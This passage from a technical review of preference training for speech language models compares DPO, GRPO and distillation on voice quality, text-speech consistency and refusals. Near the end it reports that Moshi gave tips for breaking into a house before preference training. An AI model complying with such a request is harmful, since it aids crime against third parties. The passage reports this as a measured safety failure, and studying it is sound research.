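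Because the scores change from prompt to prompt, the team smooths the weight by combining 90% of its previous value with 10% of the new one. The weight started at about 0.1 to 0.2 and settled between 0.35 and 0.55 as the model's answers improved. The threshold of 3 depends on the absolute scores of the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the rating study, it scored content about 0.6 points lower than people did and voice about a point lower, so the formula probably limits GRPO on some answers that people would find acceptable.

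### Results on VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio

Chen and colleagues trained on about 13,500 samples. They measured content with OpenAudioBench, in which a judge scores the model's text answers to five sets of spoken questions. They measured the voice with VStyle, which scores spoken replies for empathy, role play, control of acoustic qualities and how well they follow instructions about style. The table gives averages for each benchmark.

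| Training | VITA-Audio, OpenAudioBench | VITA-Audio, VStyle | Kimi-Audio, OpenAudioBench | Kimi-Audio, VStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.0 | 2.55 | 69.1 | 2.56 |
| Supervised training | 50.7 | 2.59 | 64.9 | 2.71 |
| DPO on all tokens | 35.1 | 1.22 | 61.8 | 1.70 |
| DPO on text tokens | 54.4 | 2.56 | – | – |
| GRPO on all tokens | 55.4 | 2.43 | 69.2 | 2.65 |
| GRPO on text tokens | 56.2 | 2.56 | – | – |
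| WavAlign's mixed loss | 57.6 | 2.91 | 70.8 | 2.90 |

DPO on all tokens severely degraded VITA-Audio's voice. Its empathy score fell from 4.01 to 1.05, and its scores for role play and style instructions also fell sharply. DPO on text tokens alone avoided this collapse but left both averages almost unchanged. Both versions of DPO also weakened the model's refusals.

The damage to content is less clear than the OpenAudioBench average suggests. DPO on all tokens cut the score on OpenAudioBench's Alpaca questions from 60.6 to 20.1, but cut the score on VoiceBench's AlpacaEval questions only from 3.83 to 3.60. The average across four other VoiceBench tests, covering knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, fell from 51.9 to 48.3. This difference is hard to explain because both benchmarks score the text, so the 20-point drop in the OpenAudioBench average shouldn't be taken as a measure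 of how much the model forgot.

GRPO on all tokens did little harm. VITA-Audio gained 0.4 points on content and lost 0.12 on style, while Kimi-Audio improved very slightly on both. Leaving out the speech tokens raised VITA-Audio's scores above the all-token result by 0.8 points on content and 0.13 on style, but differences this small could be chance. The collapse therefore comes more from offline DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers, than from including speech tokens in the loss.

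Supervised training made the content worse on both models. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because such a small dataset had to cover many different skills. Adding GRPO as a separate second stage made the content even worse, with an OpenAudioBench average of 47.4 on VITA-Audio. Combining the two in a single stage gave the best averages on both models.

The style results need some caution because Gemini 2.5 Pro both supplied the rewards and scored VStyle. But people also preferred the trained VITA-Audio overall on 68.8% of items, and the original on 17.5%. For naturalness alone, the split was 66.2% to 20.0%. The paper gives the number of items as 80 in one place and 40 in another, but only 80 fits the percentages. This comparison supports the method as a whole but can't show whether leaving the speech tokens out of GRPO caused the improvement.

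Another experiment on VITA-Audio varied which tokens the GRPO loss covered while keeping supervised training on all tokens. The content score is the average of the same four VoiceBench tests. The original model scores 51.9.

| Tokens in the GRPO loss | Weight on GRPO | Content | VStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Fixed at 0.5 | 48.70 | 2.48 |
| Text | Fixed at 0.5 | 52.60 | 2.60 |
| Text | Fixed at 0.3 | 49.94 | 2.72 |
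| All | Varies with the scores | 48.84 | 2.50 |
| Text | Varies, without smoothing | 53.15 | 2.53 |
| Text | Varies, with smoothing | 55.24 | 2.92 |

Here the choice of tokens made a larger difference. Limiting GRPO to text tokens scored higher on content than applying it to all tokens, by 3.9 points with equal fixed weights and 6.4 with the variable weight. Varying the weight helped only when GRPO was limited to text. Both versions with GRPO on all tokens scored below the original model, although GRPO on all tokens without supervised training had scored 52.0. The supervised and preference losses may have conflicted on the speech tokens, but the experiment doesn't test that.

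Chen and colleagues acknowledge that audio judges are less reliable than text judges and that their findings might change with a better-calibrated one. They also lacked the resources to test PPO, another reinforcement learning method, with feedback on individual speech tokens or frames. Their case against training speech tokens on preferences therefore applies only to training with current judges and one score per reply.

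### Why DPO may have done more damage than GRPO

Chen and colleagues attribute the DPO collapse to noisy or uninformative judgments of sound. That can't fully explain it, because GRPO on all tokens also relied on an unreliable audio judge. The way they built the DPO pairs suggests another reason. A judge scored each of eight answers separately for content and voice, and the team averaged the two scores. They used the answer with the highest average as the preferred answer and the one with the lowest as the rejected answer, provided the averages differed by at least 0.5.

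Suppose the best answer scores 5 for content and 2 for voice, an average of 3.5, and the worst scores 2 for content and 4 for voice, an average of 3.0. The pair qualifies for training, and DPO on all tokens trains the model towards the speech tokens of the worse-sounding answer. Answers to the same prompt vary more in content than in voice, so content will often decide which answer is preferred, and the label on the speech tokens will have little to do with how they sound.

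DPO also depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. If training lowers the preferred answer's speech by 40 and the rejected answer's speech by 100, the gap improves by 60 and the loss falls, even though the model has become less likely to produce either recording. The loss doesn't measure whether the speech the model now produces sounds good.

GRPO has more protection against this. It samples new answers throughout training, so if the voice starts to break down, the judge can give the broken speech a low score. Clipping and the penalty for moving away from the reference model also limit each update. These differences are plausible causes, but the comparison changes all of them at once, so it can't show which one mattered. GRPO also changed the original models very little, which may partly explain why it did little harm.

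### DPO on a model with no text tokens

*Align-SLM* (Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2024) applied offline DPO to the speech tokens of TWIST, a textless model that continues a recording, and improved the model. The training data came from audiobooks rather than conversations.

The speech model TWIST was given about three seconds of speech and generated five continuations. After the speech tokens were converted back to audio, the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed each continuation, and the language model Mistral 7B rated the transcript from 1 to 5 for how likely and meaningful a continuation it was. Continuations that scored at least 3 could be preferred, and those that scored 1 could be rejected. Continuations that repeated themselves too much were also rejected. For the opening "a man was looking in from the corridor behind", one preferred continuation had the man being seen and spoken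 to, while a rejected one introduced a talking dog.

A second reward, tested on the 1.3-billion-parameter version of TWIST, used the transcript's perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict the text. The StoryCloze tests in the table measure how often TWIST favours the more plausible of two endings to a spoken story, where chance is 50%. The wrong endings are random in the easier test and chosen to be misleading in the harder one.

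| Measure | Before DPO | DPO with perplexity | DPO with Mistral's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 114.9 | 52.1 | 100.5 |
| Easier StoryCloze | 69.7% | 67.7% | 74.2% |
| Harder StoryCloze | 52.7% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o's rating of continuations | 1.82 | 1.85 | 2.06 |
| Predicted audio quality | 3.99 | 4.00 | 3.98 |

This is the cleanest test of reward quality in any of these studies, because the model and the training method stayed the same. Perplexity, which the reward was designed to lower, fell by more than half, but the model got worse at recognising a sensible ending. Lin and colleagues suggest that it had learned to favour grammar over meaning, since its score on a grammar test rose more than it did with Mistral's ratings. Even so, the decline was far milder than VITA-Audio's collapse.

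Preference training with Mistral's ratings raised a seven-billion-parameter version's score on the easier StoryCloze test from 75.4% to 83.8%. A second round used new continuations sampled from the trained model and stricter thresholds, which brings offline DPO closer to online training. With this round and more data, the score reached 86.8%. A cascade scored 94.8% and people scored 90.2%. Listeners also rated continuations from a version trained for two rounds as more meaningful than the original model's, at 3.73 against 3.48 out of 5.

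Predicted audio quality stayed about the same or rose, but DPO had little opportunity to damage the voice in TWIST. The model's 500 speech units mostly record content, and the tokeniser merges repeated units, which removes much of the timing. A separate decoder, which DPO didn't train, turns the units into sound. VITA-Audio's collapse in expressive speech involved qualities that TWIST's tokens barely represent. The transcription step in *Align-SLM* also gave some protection against garbled speech, because speech that Whisper can't understand is unlikely to produce a sensible transcript.

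### Separate preference pairs for words and sound

Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained a model that has both kinds of token and improved its speech with offline DPO. The model is built on a text model with 1.7 billion parameters. It transcribes the user's turn, writes its reply, and then generates the speech. The researchers call this a chain of thought, although the intermediate steps are a transcript and a text plan rather than reasoning about the answer.

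They created four sets of preference pairs from recorded telephone conversations and mixed them during training.

| What the pair compares | How the team chose the better answer | Tokens in the loss | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Score from a language model, with a check for repetition | Text | 51,100 |
| Audio quality | Score from UTMOS, an automatic measure of naturalness | Speech | 32,000 |
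| Intelligibility | Word error rate against the model's text | Speech | 61,000 |
| Emotion | Similarity to the emotion in the human speaker's reply | Speech | 21,600 |

For a content pair, the model writes ten replies, and the loss covers only their text. For the other pairs, it speaks the same text ten times. If $T$ is that text, $h$ is the conversation so far, and $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the better and worse recordings, then

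$$\log \pi(T, S^+ \mid h) - \log \pi(T, S^- \mid h) = \log \pi(S^+ \mid h, T) - \log \pi(S^- \mid h, T)$$

Both recordings have the same text, so the text's probability cancels out of the preference loss. Only the difference in speech remains, which is also what the judge compared. A recording therefore can't win by giving a better answer, whereas it could in the *WavAlign* pairs.

Arora and colleagues trained some versions on one kind of pair and others on several kinds. The next table shows the main results. Each figure under "One kind of pair" comes from a version trained for that measure. Emotion rank is a system's average place when the systems are ordered by how well they match the emotion of the human reply, so a lower number is better.

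| Measure | Before DPO | One kind of pair | Content, quality and intelligibility | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content score out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.33 | 6.29 | 6.33 |
| Naturalness (UTMOS) | 2.16 | 3.06 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Word error rate | 6.1% | 3.3% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Emotion rank | 2.29 | 1.98 | – | 3.00 |

Audio quality and intelligibility improved a lot, and content didn't get worse. Training on content pairs alone raised the average score by only 0.15, mainly because the share of replies scoring below 5 fell from 10.2% to 7.1%. Training on all four kinds of pair made emotion worse than it was before DPO. Arora and colleagues think the content judge may have scored safe, generic replies higher, and such replies leave less to express. In one example, a user talks about going into teaching and the trained model replies only that it thinks that's true.

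These results don't establish that the voice sounds better to people. UTMOS scores were used both to choose the training pairs and to evaluate the finished model, so the higher score may partly reflect training towards that measure. The word error rates are also lower because, at inference, the system generates ten recordings and keeps the one that Whisper transcribes most accurately. The version without DPO used the same selection step, so DPO did improve the word error rate, but a system that generates speech once would make more errors.

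Arora and colleagues also adapted the method to a duplex model, which listens and speaks in alternating two-second blocks. A judge can't easily score half a sentence, so the preference still covers the whole reply, and the loss adds up the log-probabilities of its blocks. The content score rose only from 5.95 to 6.00, though the wording of the replies came closer to that of the human ones. They report no audio measures for this model, so the evidence that speech tokens can benefit comes from the model that takes turns.

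For content, they tried the loss on text tokens alone and on text and speech tokens together, and chose text alone because it gave the strongest and most stable improvements. Their work shows that speech tokens can be trained on preferences about sound, but it agrees with *WavAlign* and the Moshi study that they shouldn't be trained on preferences about words when the model has a text plan.

### Whether rewards, sampling or text explain the results

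The experiments differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison, but together they rule out some simple explanations.

| Experiment | Tokens in the loss | What the judge compared | Answers used in training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, DPO | Text and speech | Content and voice, averaged | Fixed | Voice collapsed |
| Chen and colleagues, GRPO | Text and speech | The spoken reply | Sampled during training | Little change |
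| Moshi, joint loss | Text and speech | Content and timing | Fixed | Slightly worse answers |
| Lin and colleagues | Speech, with no text | Content of the transcript | Fixed in each round | Better content |
| Arora and colleagues, speech pairs | Speech, with the text held constant | Sound | Fixed | Better automatic audio scores |

Offline training isn't enough by itself to cause a collapse, because Lin and colleagues and Arora and colleagues both succeeded with it. In *Voxtral TTS*, DPO on fixed recordings of a given text also reduced word errors in most languages. Training on fresh samples may still be less sensitive to a poor judge, as the GRPO results on VITA-Audio suggest.

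Reward quality matters. In *Align-SLM*, changing the reward turned a drop on the easier StoryCloze test into a gain. Better ways to score speech are also becoming available. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) found in *ParaS2S* that general audio models often infer a speaker's tone from the words instead of the voice. They trained separate analysers on recordings of the same sentences in different styles, so that the analysers couldn't infer the style from the words. A language model then used the analysers' descriptions to score how well a spoken reply's content and style suited the user.

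Yang and colleagues trained a faster model to imitate those scores and used it as the reward for GRPO. The model trained with GRPO beat supervised training by more than 10% on their benchmark, in both automatic and human evaluations. Starting from ten hours of demonstrations, it matched supervised training on fifty hours. Shen and colleagues also report more natural speech after online reinforcement learning with a judge trained on human ratings. Such judges are still new, and *SDiaReward* (2026), which trains one on 11,000 preference pairs, describes reliable rewards for spoken dialogue as underexplored.

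But a weak reward doesn't by itself explain why VITA-Audio collapsed. Applying DPO only to text tokens, with preferences built in the same way, left the model almost unchanged. The collapse occurred when DPO was also applied to the speech tokens.

A text stream changes how much of the content the speech tokens determine. In TWIST, speech tokens are the only tokens that carry the content, so a judgment of the content applies to them. In VITA-Audio, the text tokens already determine most of the wording, so the same judgment gives the speech tokens little useful guidance. Arora and colleagues show that preference training can still work on speech tokens when there is a text stream, but their preference pairs keep the text constant so that the judgment is about sound.

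These results are best explained by speech tokens being able to learn from a preference when they cause the difference the judge scored. No one has yet tested this directly on VITA-Audio. A test could run offline DPO on its speech tokens twice with the same judge, once using answers with different words and once using different recordings of the same words. If only the first run damaged the voice, the main cause would be how the pairs were built. If both did, the judge or DPO would be the more likely cause.

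## Whether the voice says what the text plan says

Voice assistant users hear the speech and often never see the text plan, so preference training on the text helps them only if the improvement reaches the voice. Suppose someone asks what twelve pens cost at three for two pounds. One model may answer "eight pounds" when it only has to write, but put "six pounds" in its text plan when it also has to speak. Another may write "eight pounds" in its plan and then say "eighty pounds". Both users hear a wrong price, but the first model needs better text tokens and the second needs better speech tokens.

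### Measuring the two losses

Tan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation*, measured how much the plan suffers. They gave a model the same spoken questions in two modes, one that produces only text and one that produces text and speech together, and scored the text from both. The difference in accuracy is the output-mode gap. A matching measure for the voice, the plan-voice gap, compares the text plan with a transcript of the speech from the same answer:

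$$\text{output-mode gap} = A_{\text{text only}} - A_{\text{plan}}, \qquad \text{plan-voice gap} = A_{\text{plan}} - A_{\text{speech}}$$

Each $A$ is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly in text-only mode, in the text written alongside speech, or in the transcribed speech. The gaps add up to the total difference in accuracy between text-only and spoken answers.

Measuring the plan-voice gap requires a speech recogniser, unlike the output-mode gap, where both scores come from text. If the recogniser mishears a correct answer, the voice looks worse than it is. In *SpokenUS*, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) synthesised 500 dialogues with a separate speech synthesiser and transcribed them with Whisper, and 4.69% of the words differed from the source text. The synthesiser probably made some of those errors, but a voice model that read its plan as accurately as the synthesiser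 did would still appear to get about one word in twenty wrong.

A recogniser can also make the voice seem clearer than it is, because it may use context to transcribe a slurred word correctly when a listener might not understand it. Differences in format, such as "£8" in the plan and "eight pounds" in the transcript, also affect the comparison. On one translation test, Hu and colleagues report a score of 31.40 for PRIME-Speech's text and 33.24 for the transcript of its speech. The score measures overlap with a reference translation, so the transcript may have scored higher only because its formatting matched the references better.

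Many studies report the word error rate between the text plan and the transcript instead of a difference in accuracy. Word error rate can detect misreadings even in answers that have no single correct result, but it counts every word equally. If the voice ends an 80-word solution with "eighty" instead of "eight", the spoken answer is wrong, but the word error rate is only 1.25%.

### How much the text suffers

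Tan and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, tested two interleaved models on the 1,402 spoken maths questions in Spoken-MQA and on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, converted to synthetic speech. The same program extracted and scored the final answer in every condition.

| Model and test | Text only | Text plan | Speech | Output-mode gap | Plan-voice gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-2-mini, Spoken-MQA | 75.32% | 32.45% | 28.67% | 42.87 | 3.78 |
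| Step-Audio-2-mini, GSM8K | 69.22% | 39.50% | 36.16% | 29.72 | 3.34 |
| Baichuan-Audio, Spoken-MQA | 66.26% | 53.85% | 50.14% | 12.41 | 3.71 |
| Baichuan-Audio, GSM8K | 58.23% | 47.84% | 43.82% | 10.39 | 4.02 |

On Spoken-MQA, Step-Audio-2-mini's accuracy falls by more than half when it answers in speech. Almost all of the loss is already in the text it generates. The speech loses fewer than four more points, so the spoken answer mostly matches the text, whether the text is right or wrong.

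The first cause to suspect is the speech tokens in the model's context. In text-only mode, each new text token follows only the question and the text so far. In an interleaved answer, runs of speech tokens separate the parts of the model's reasoning, and the model has to resume that reasoning after each run.

A longer chain of thought should then widen the output-mode gap, and it did. The team gave Step-Audio-2-mini 1,000 human-recorded reasoning questions, not limited to maths, and asked for either a short answer or explicit reasoning. With short answers, accuracy was 56.8% in text only and 48.6% in the plan, a gap of 8.2 points. With explicit reasoning, text-only accuracy rose slightly to 58.6%, but the plan's accuracy fell to 39.6%, a gap of 19.0 points.

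But this doesn't prove that the speech tokens cause the gap. Step-Audio-2-mini had a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, and in the speaking mode that limit covered speech as well as text. Some long solutions may have hit the limit before the final number, and the paper doesn't report how many did. This may have widened Step-Audio-2-mini's gap, but it can't explain Baichuan-Audio's gap of 10 to 12 points, because that model's limit counted only text tokens. A model may also write differently when it speaks, showing less of its working. Removing the speech tokens from the context while keeping everything else about the speaking mode would show how much of the gap they cause.

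### Teaching the speaking mode to write as well as the text-only mode

The model writes much better answers in text-only mode, so Tan and colleagues used that mode to train its speech mode. They made two copies of the model, a frozen teacher and a student. They created the training questions by converting 27,847 written prompts into synthetic speech.

The student first answers a question in its speaking mode, which gives a sequence of mixed text and speech tokens. At a text position, the student predicts the next token from that full mixed history. The teacher gets the same spoken question and the student's text up to that point, but with the speech tokens taken out, and makes its own prediction in text-only mode. Training moves the student's prediction towards the teacher's:

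$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{v} q(v \mid x, h^T)\,\log p_\theta(v \mid x, h)\Big]$$

$x$ is the spoken question, $h$ is the mixed history of text and speech tokens, and $h^T$ is the same history with only the text tokens. $q$ is the teacher's probability for each text token $v$, limited to the teacher's 32 most likely candidates, and $p_\theta$ is the student's probability. The student has to learn to predict the next text token as if the history contained no speech tokens.

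This loss changes weights that also generate speech, so the team added a second term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}}$$

At speech tokens and at the control tokens that manage the output, the frozen model also receives the full mixed history, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}}$ penalises the student for departing from the frozen model's predictions. This is distillation rather than preference training, because no judge compares answers. But like a masked preference loss, it is meant to change the words without changing the voice.

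The table gives Step-Audio-2-mini's accuracy after this training and after three alternatives.

| Training | Spoken-MQA, plan | Spoken-MQA, speech | GSM8K, plan | GSM8K, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.45% | 28.67% | 39.50% | 36.16% |
| Imitating its own text-only answers | 31.60% | 28.32% | 42.76% | 39.80% |
| Distillation | 58.92% | 36.16% | 56.86% | 35.25% |
| Distillation without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}}$ | 59.99% | 29.74% | 58.38% | 30.02% |
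| Distillation over the full vocabulary | 60.70% | 11.20% | 55.80% | 13.04% |

Distillation greatly improved the text plan and barely changed text-only accuracy. On Spoken-MQA, text-only accuracy was 75.18% afterwards, and the output-mode gap fell from 42.87 points to 16.26. Training the model to imitate good text-only answers did little for the plan on Spoken-MQA, probably because those answers contain no speech and so give the model no practice at writing text between stretches of speech. Training it to imitate its own mixed answers lowered the plan's accuracy to 23.61%.

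The student also benefited from learning the teacher's uncertainty. When it learned only from the teacher's most likely token, the plan scored 40.94% on Spoken-MQA instead of 58.92%. The plan's score also rose with more data, from 36.95% after 2,000 prompts to 49.71% after 8,000, although more data also meant more training steps.

### Why the better plan barely reached the voice

The text plan improved much more than the speech. On Spoken-MQA, the plan gained 26.47 points and the speech gained 7.49. The gap between them grew from 3.78 points to 22.76, so most of the plan's improvement didn't carry over to the speech. On GSM8K, the plan gained 17.36 points, but the spoken answers lost 0.91. Simple imitation of text-only answers gave the best spoken accuracy on GSM8K, though with a much weaker plan.

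The gap between plan accuracy and spoken accuracy can grow simply because more plans are correct. Dividing spoken accuracy by plan accuracy corrects for this. If the speech is rarely right when the plan is wrong, the ratio is roughly the share of correct plans that are still correct when spoken. It fell from 88% to 61% on Spoken-MQA and from 92% to 62% on GSM8K. The speech had become less faithful to the text, despite the term meant to prevent this.

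The paper doesn't establish why. One possible reason is that the training sequences came from the model before it improved, so the student had little training in voicing the plans it would later write. Another is the token limit. Text runs ahead of speech in an interleaved answer, so the limit can cut off the voice after the plan is complete, and the result of a maths problem usually comes last. Training on fresh sequences from the improving student raised the plan's accuracy by a further 2.57 points on Spoken-MQA and 2.73 on GSM8K, but the paper gives no spoken results for that version.

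Distillation over the full vocabulary damaged speech the most. The student matched the teacher's probabilities for every kind of token, instead of only its preferences among text tokens. A teacher in text-only mode gives almost no probability to speech or control tokens, so the student was probably learning to avoid them at the points where it should start speaking. Its text plan scored highest of all the versions on Spoken-MQA, at 60.70%, so a developer who checked only the text would have chosen it, even though its spoken accuracy fell to 11.20%.

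Baichuan-Audio changed less, and its spoken accuracy held up better. On Spoken-MQA, the accuracy of its text plan rose from 53.85% to 60.06% and that of its speech from 50.14% to 53.07%. On GSM8K, the plan rose from 47.84% to 48.98% and the speech from 43.82% to 46.17%, which slightly narrowed the gap between them. For this model, the team measured departures from the original speech predictions exactly, rather than over the 32 most likely tokens, and gave them more weight. It's unclear whether this kept the speech steadier, because the plan also changed much less and the two models differ in design.

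Preference training on text tokens carries a similar risk, though the evidence is weaker. Text-only preference training brought Moshi's speech slightly closer to its text in one voice and moved it further away in another. Both changes were much smaller than the one in Step-Audio-2-mini.

### Why the text has to run ahead

An obvious way to protect the plan would be to separate the text and speech more in time, and the order of the tokens matters a great deal. As with Moshi, text that comes after the sound only transcribes it, so the speech tokens have to determine the answer.

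Generating speech tokens is a poor way to determine what a voice model says. In *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026) trained small models on matched data to continue a recording of about three seconds. One model generated only text, another only speech, and a third both, with the text starting two frames (160 milliseconds) ahead of the speech. They used a separate language model to measure the perplexity of each continuation. The results for conversational speech from the Emilia collection were as follows.

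| What the perplexity measures | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Text from the text-only model | 30.2 |
| Text plan of the combined model | 45.1 |
| Transcribed speech of the combined model | 53.0 |
| Transcribed speech of the speech-only model | 186.5 |

Again, the text is less coherent when the model also has to produce speech, and the speech is a little less coherent than the text. Both losses are much smaller than the loss from having no text plan. As the combined model trained, its text became coherent first and its speech slowly caught up, which fits the idea that the model learns to make its speech follow its text. The speech-only model sounded slightly better, with a predicted quality of 3.19 against 3.07 on a five-point scale.

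Like other scores based on transcripts, perplexity can be distorted by errors in transcription. When Chou and colleagues trained and tested the combined model on synthesised web text, the transcript of its speech had a lower, and so better, perplexity than its text plan (48.3 against 54.0). Whisper may have smoothed the wording as it transcribed.

*Step-Audio-AQAA* compares ways of mixing text and speech tokens within one model. GPT-4o judged the answers for chat quality, relevance and factual accuracy. The table adds a rough estimate of how much speech each run of tokens covers, based on the model's rate of about 42 speech tokens a second and ordinary English speaking speed.

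| Arrangement | Text in each run | Speech in each run | Chat | Relevance | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech only | – | – | 1.72 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 6 text, 50 speech | 1.8 seconds' worth | 1.2 seconds | 1.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 3 text, 5 speech | 0.9 seconds' worth | 0.12 seconds | 1.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 text, 15 speech | 3 seconds' worth | 0.36 seconds | 4.03 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| All text, then speech | The whole answer | The whole answer | 4.01 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

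The StepFun team attributes better quality to text that adequately covers the speech that follows it. That fits the failure of the 6:50 mixture, where the text is barely ahead and a fast or wordy sentence could use up the lead. It doesn't fit the failure of the 3:5 mixture, which supplies text almost as fast as the successful 10:15 one and far faster than the voice can use it. Its score of zero for relevance suggests that something went wrong in training, perhaps because runs of three tokens split the text too finely. So a lead seems to be necessary, but this experiment shows that it isn't always sufficient.

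Writing the whole text answer before the speech scored no better than the 10:15 mixture, and slightly worse on factual accuracy. If speech tokens had badly disrupted the text in the 10:15 version, writing the text first should have helped, because speech can't affect text that is already complete. However, ordinary chat needs less multi-step working than a maths problem, and *Step-Audio-AQAA* is a far larger model than Step-Audio-2-mini, so the large output-mode gap may be specific to certain models and tasks.

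Parallel models have less room to separate text and audio, since they produce both at every step. *LongCat-Next* (2026) compares parallel and serial generation within one model, which learned to handle random delays between text and audio. On a set of spoken factual questions, the model scored 79.33% in parallel and 81.67% in series. The loss was again larger on questions that need reasoning, where the scores were 74.95% and 80.30%.

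### What each design can get wrong

In a thinker-talker model, the thinker never receives the talker's speech tokens. Apart from random sampling, it writes the same answer to a prompt whether or not the answer is spoken, so the output-mode gap should be zero. Training the thinker to handle speech may have weakened its writing in general, but generating speech can't degrade the text of a particular answer. Nor can it do so in a cascade or in a frozen language model with an added speech decoder, such as PRIME-Speech. In an interleaved or Moshi-style parallel model, however, a badly formed speech token stays in the context and can cause errors in later text.

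The talker can still misread the text, even a sentence that a safety filter has just corrected.

Three studies measured how well the speech matches the text in both kinds of model. *VocalBench-zh* (2025) reports a phoneme error rate for Mandarin, which is the share of speech sounds that differ. This measure avoids counting two characters with the same pronunciation as an error. Hu and colleagues used 28 English conversations with 179 turns, and also scored text and speech on BigBench-Audio's spoken reasoning questions. Lee and colleagues had models play a customer in 100 simulated service calls.

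| Model | Design | Phoneme errors, Mandarin | Word errors, conversations | Word errors, simulated calls | BigBench-Audio, text / speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Thinker-talker | 0.7% | 4.2% | 10.5% | 54.2 / 53.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Thinker-talker | 12.2% | 11.3% | 15.1% | 83.7 / 72.0 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Interleaved | 2.2% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 44.8 / 42.7 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | Interleaved | 33.9% | 6.2% | – | 50.9 / 47.5 |
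| Kimi-Audio | Parallel | 0.8% | 10.9% | – | 59.4 / 51.0 |
| PRIME-Speech | Frozen model with decoder | – | 3.3% | – | 66.2 / 63.4 |

No design reliably speaks what its text plan says. The two thinker-talker models differ widely on every measure, and Step-Audio-2-mini has the worst result in Mandarin but one of the better ones in English. Hu and colleagues don't specify whether the text scores for the interleaved models come from a separate text-only run. If they do, some of the drop from text to speech in those models reflects the difference between text-only and speech output modes.

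Recognition errors can't explain the worst results in Mandarin, because a cascade tested in the same way had a phoneme error rate of 0.8%, including any mistakes by the recogniser and the synthesiser. The simulated calls are harder to interpret, because models trained as assistants often played the customer badly and the speech contained booking details that a recogniser can easily get wrong.

Qwen3-Omni's results are the most interesting for alignment because its thinker is so much better than Qwen2.5-Omni's. On BigBench-Audio, Qwen3-Omni scored 29.5 points higher than the older model in text but only 18.4 points higher in speech, so the talker lost more than a third of the improvement. Qwen2.5-Omni's talker also receives the thinker's internal vectors for text. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, the newer talker receives such vectors only for audio and images, but none of these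 studies tested whether this explains the smaller gain in speech.

Another possible cause is that better answers are harder to read aloud. *VocalBench-zh* found that advanced models often write bullet points and mathematical expressions, and that several models' speech departs further from the text in long answers, repeating phrases, leaving parts out or stopping early. But the cascade's answers to open-ended questions scored 4.8 out of 5, close to Qwen3-Omni's 5.0, and its synthesiser still read its text with very few errors. The Qwen team applied DPO for word accuracy to both talkers, but this evidently didn't close the gap on the thinker's own answers.

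A talker also needs enough capacity of its own. *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026), which describes shrinking the talker in a very small open model, concludes that a talker can't be made very thin even when the thinker supplies the plan.

Hu and colleagues show that a voice can fail badly even when the text plan is good. PRIME-Speech normally keeps the text of earlier turns in memory but clears the audio at the start of each reply. When the team left the old audio in, the first two turns were still mostly intelligible, but the word error rate between text and speech rose to 66% in the third turn and was 143% from the fifth turn on. The rate exceeded 100% because the voice added words that weren't in the plan. None of the spoken answers in those later turns was correct. The language model was frozen and its text memory was the same in both versions, so all of the damage was in the speech.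 With the audio cleared, the error rate stayed below 4%.

A small gap between the text plan and the voice doesn't guarantee correct spoken answers, however. The PRIME-Speech variants whose language model could change during training lost only about half a point between text and speech on BigBench-Audio, compared with 2.8 points for the version with a frozen language model. But only about 53% of their spoken answers were correct, because their text was much weaker.

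## Whether refusals survive into the spoken answer

A voice assistant can fail to refuse in two ways. It may comply with a harmful request, or it may generate a refusal but pronounce it badly. "I can't help with that" and "I can help with that" differ by one faint sound, so a small pronunciation error can reverse the meaning. Safety tests mostly measure the first kind of failure because they score text, either the model's own text output or a transcript of its speech.

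### Moshi's refusals after preference training

In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks Moshi for the best way to break into someone's house to steal something. Before preference training, Moshi offers tips. Afterwards, it says it can't assist with anything unethical or illegal and invites a different question. Both replies begin almost as soon as the user stops talking and last about nine seconds.

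A broader test used two benchmarks, ALERT and XSTest. ALERT contains prompts about subjects such as weapons, kidnapping and drugs. XSTest mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, so a model that refuses everything scores badly. A speech recogniser transcribed Moshi's spoken replies, and a classifier called WildGuard labelled each transcript as a refusal or as compliance. The table gives the percentage of replies that, by these labels, correctly refused or complied.

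| Training | ALERT | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 80.0 | 61.8 | 70.9 |
| Preference loss on text only | 85.3 | 70.4 | 77.8 |
| One preference loss on text and speech together | 80.8 | 58.6 | 69.7 |
| Separate preference losses on text and speech | 81.6 | 58.2 | 69.9 |
| Preference loss on text, supervised loss on speech | 84.3 | 72.2 | 78.3 |
| Text only, pairs with better content | 79.9 | 55.4 | 67.7 |
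| Text only, pairs where Moshi failed to answer | 84.5 | 69.8 | 77.2 |

The text-only loss raised the average by 6.9 points, but adding a preference loss on speech tokens eliminated the gain. Adding a supervised loss on speech instead did not eliminate it, even though that version was the worst of the four at answering factual questions.

Training Moshi only on pairs in which the preferred reply had better content left its ALERT score unchanged and lowered its XSTest score by 6.4 points. This is surprising because the judge that picked out Moshi's bad replies rated them for safety, among other things, so these pairs should have taught it to refuse harmful requests. One possible reason is that the judge also marked down an overly defensive tone that led to frequent refusals, so some of the pairs may have discouraged refusing.

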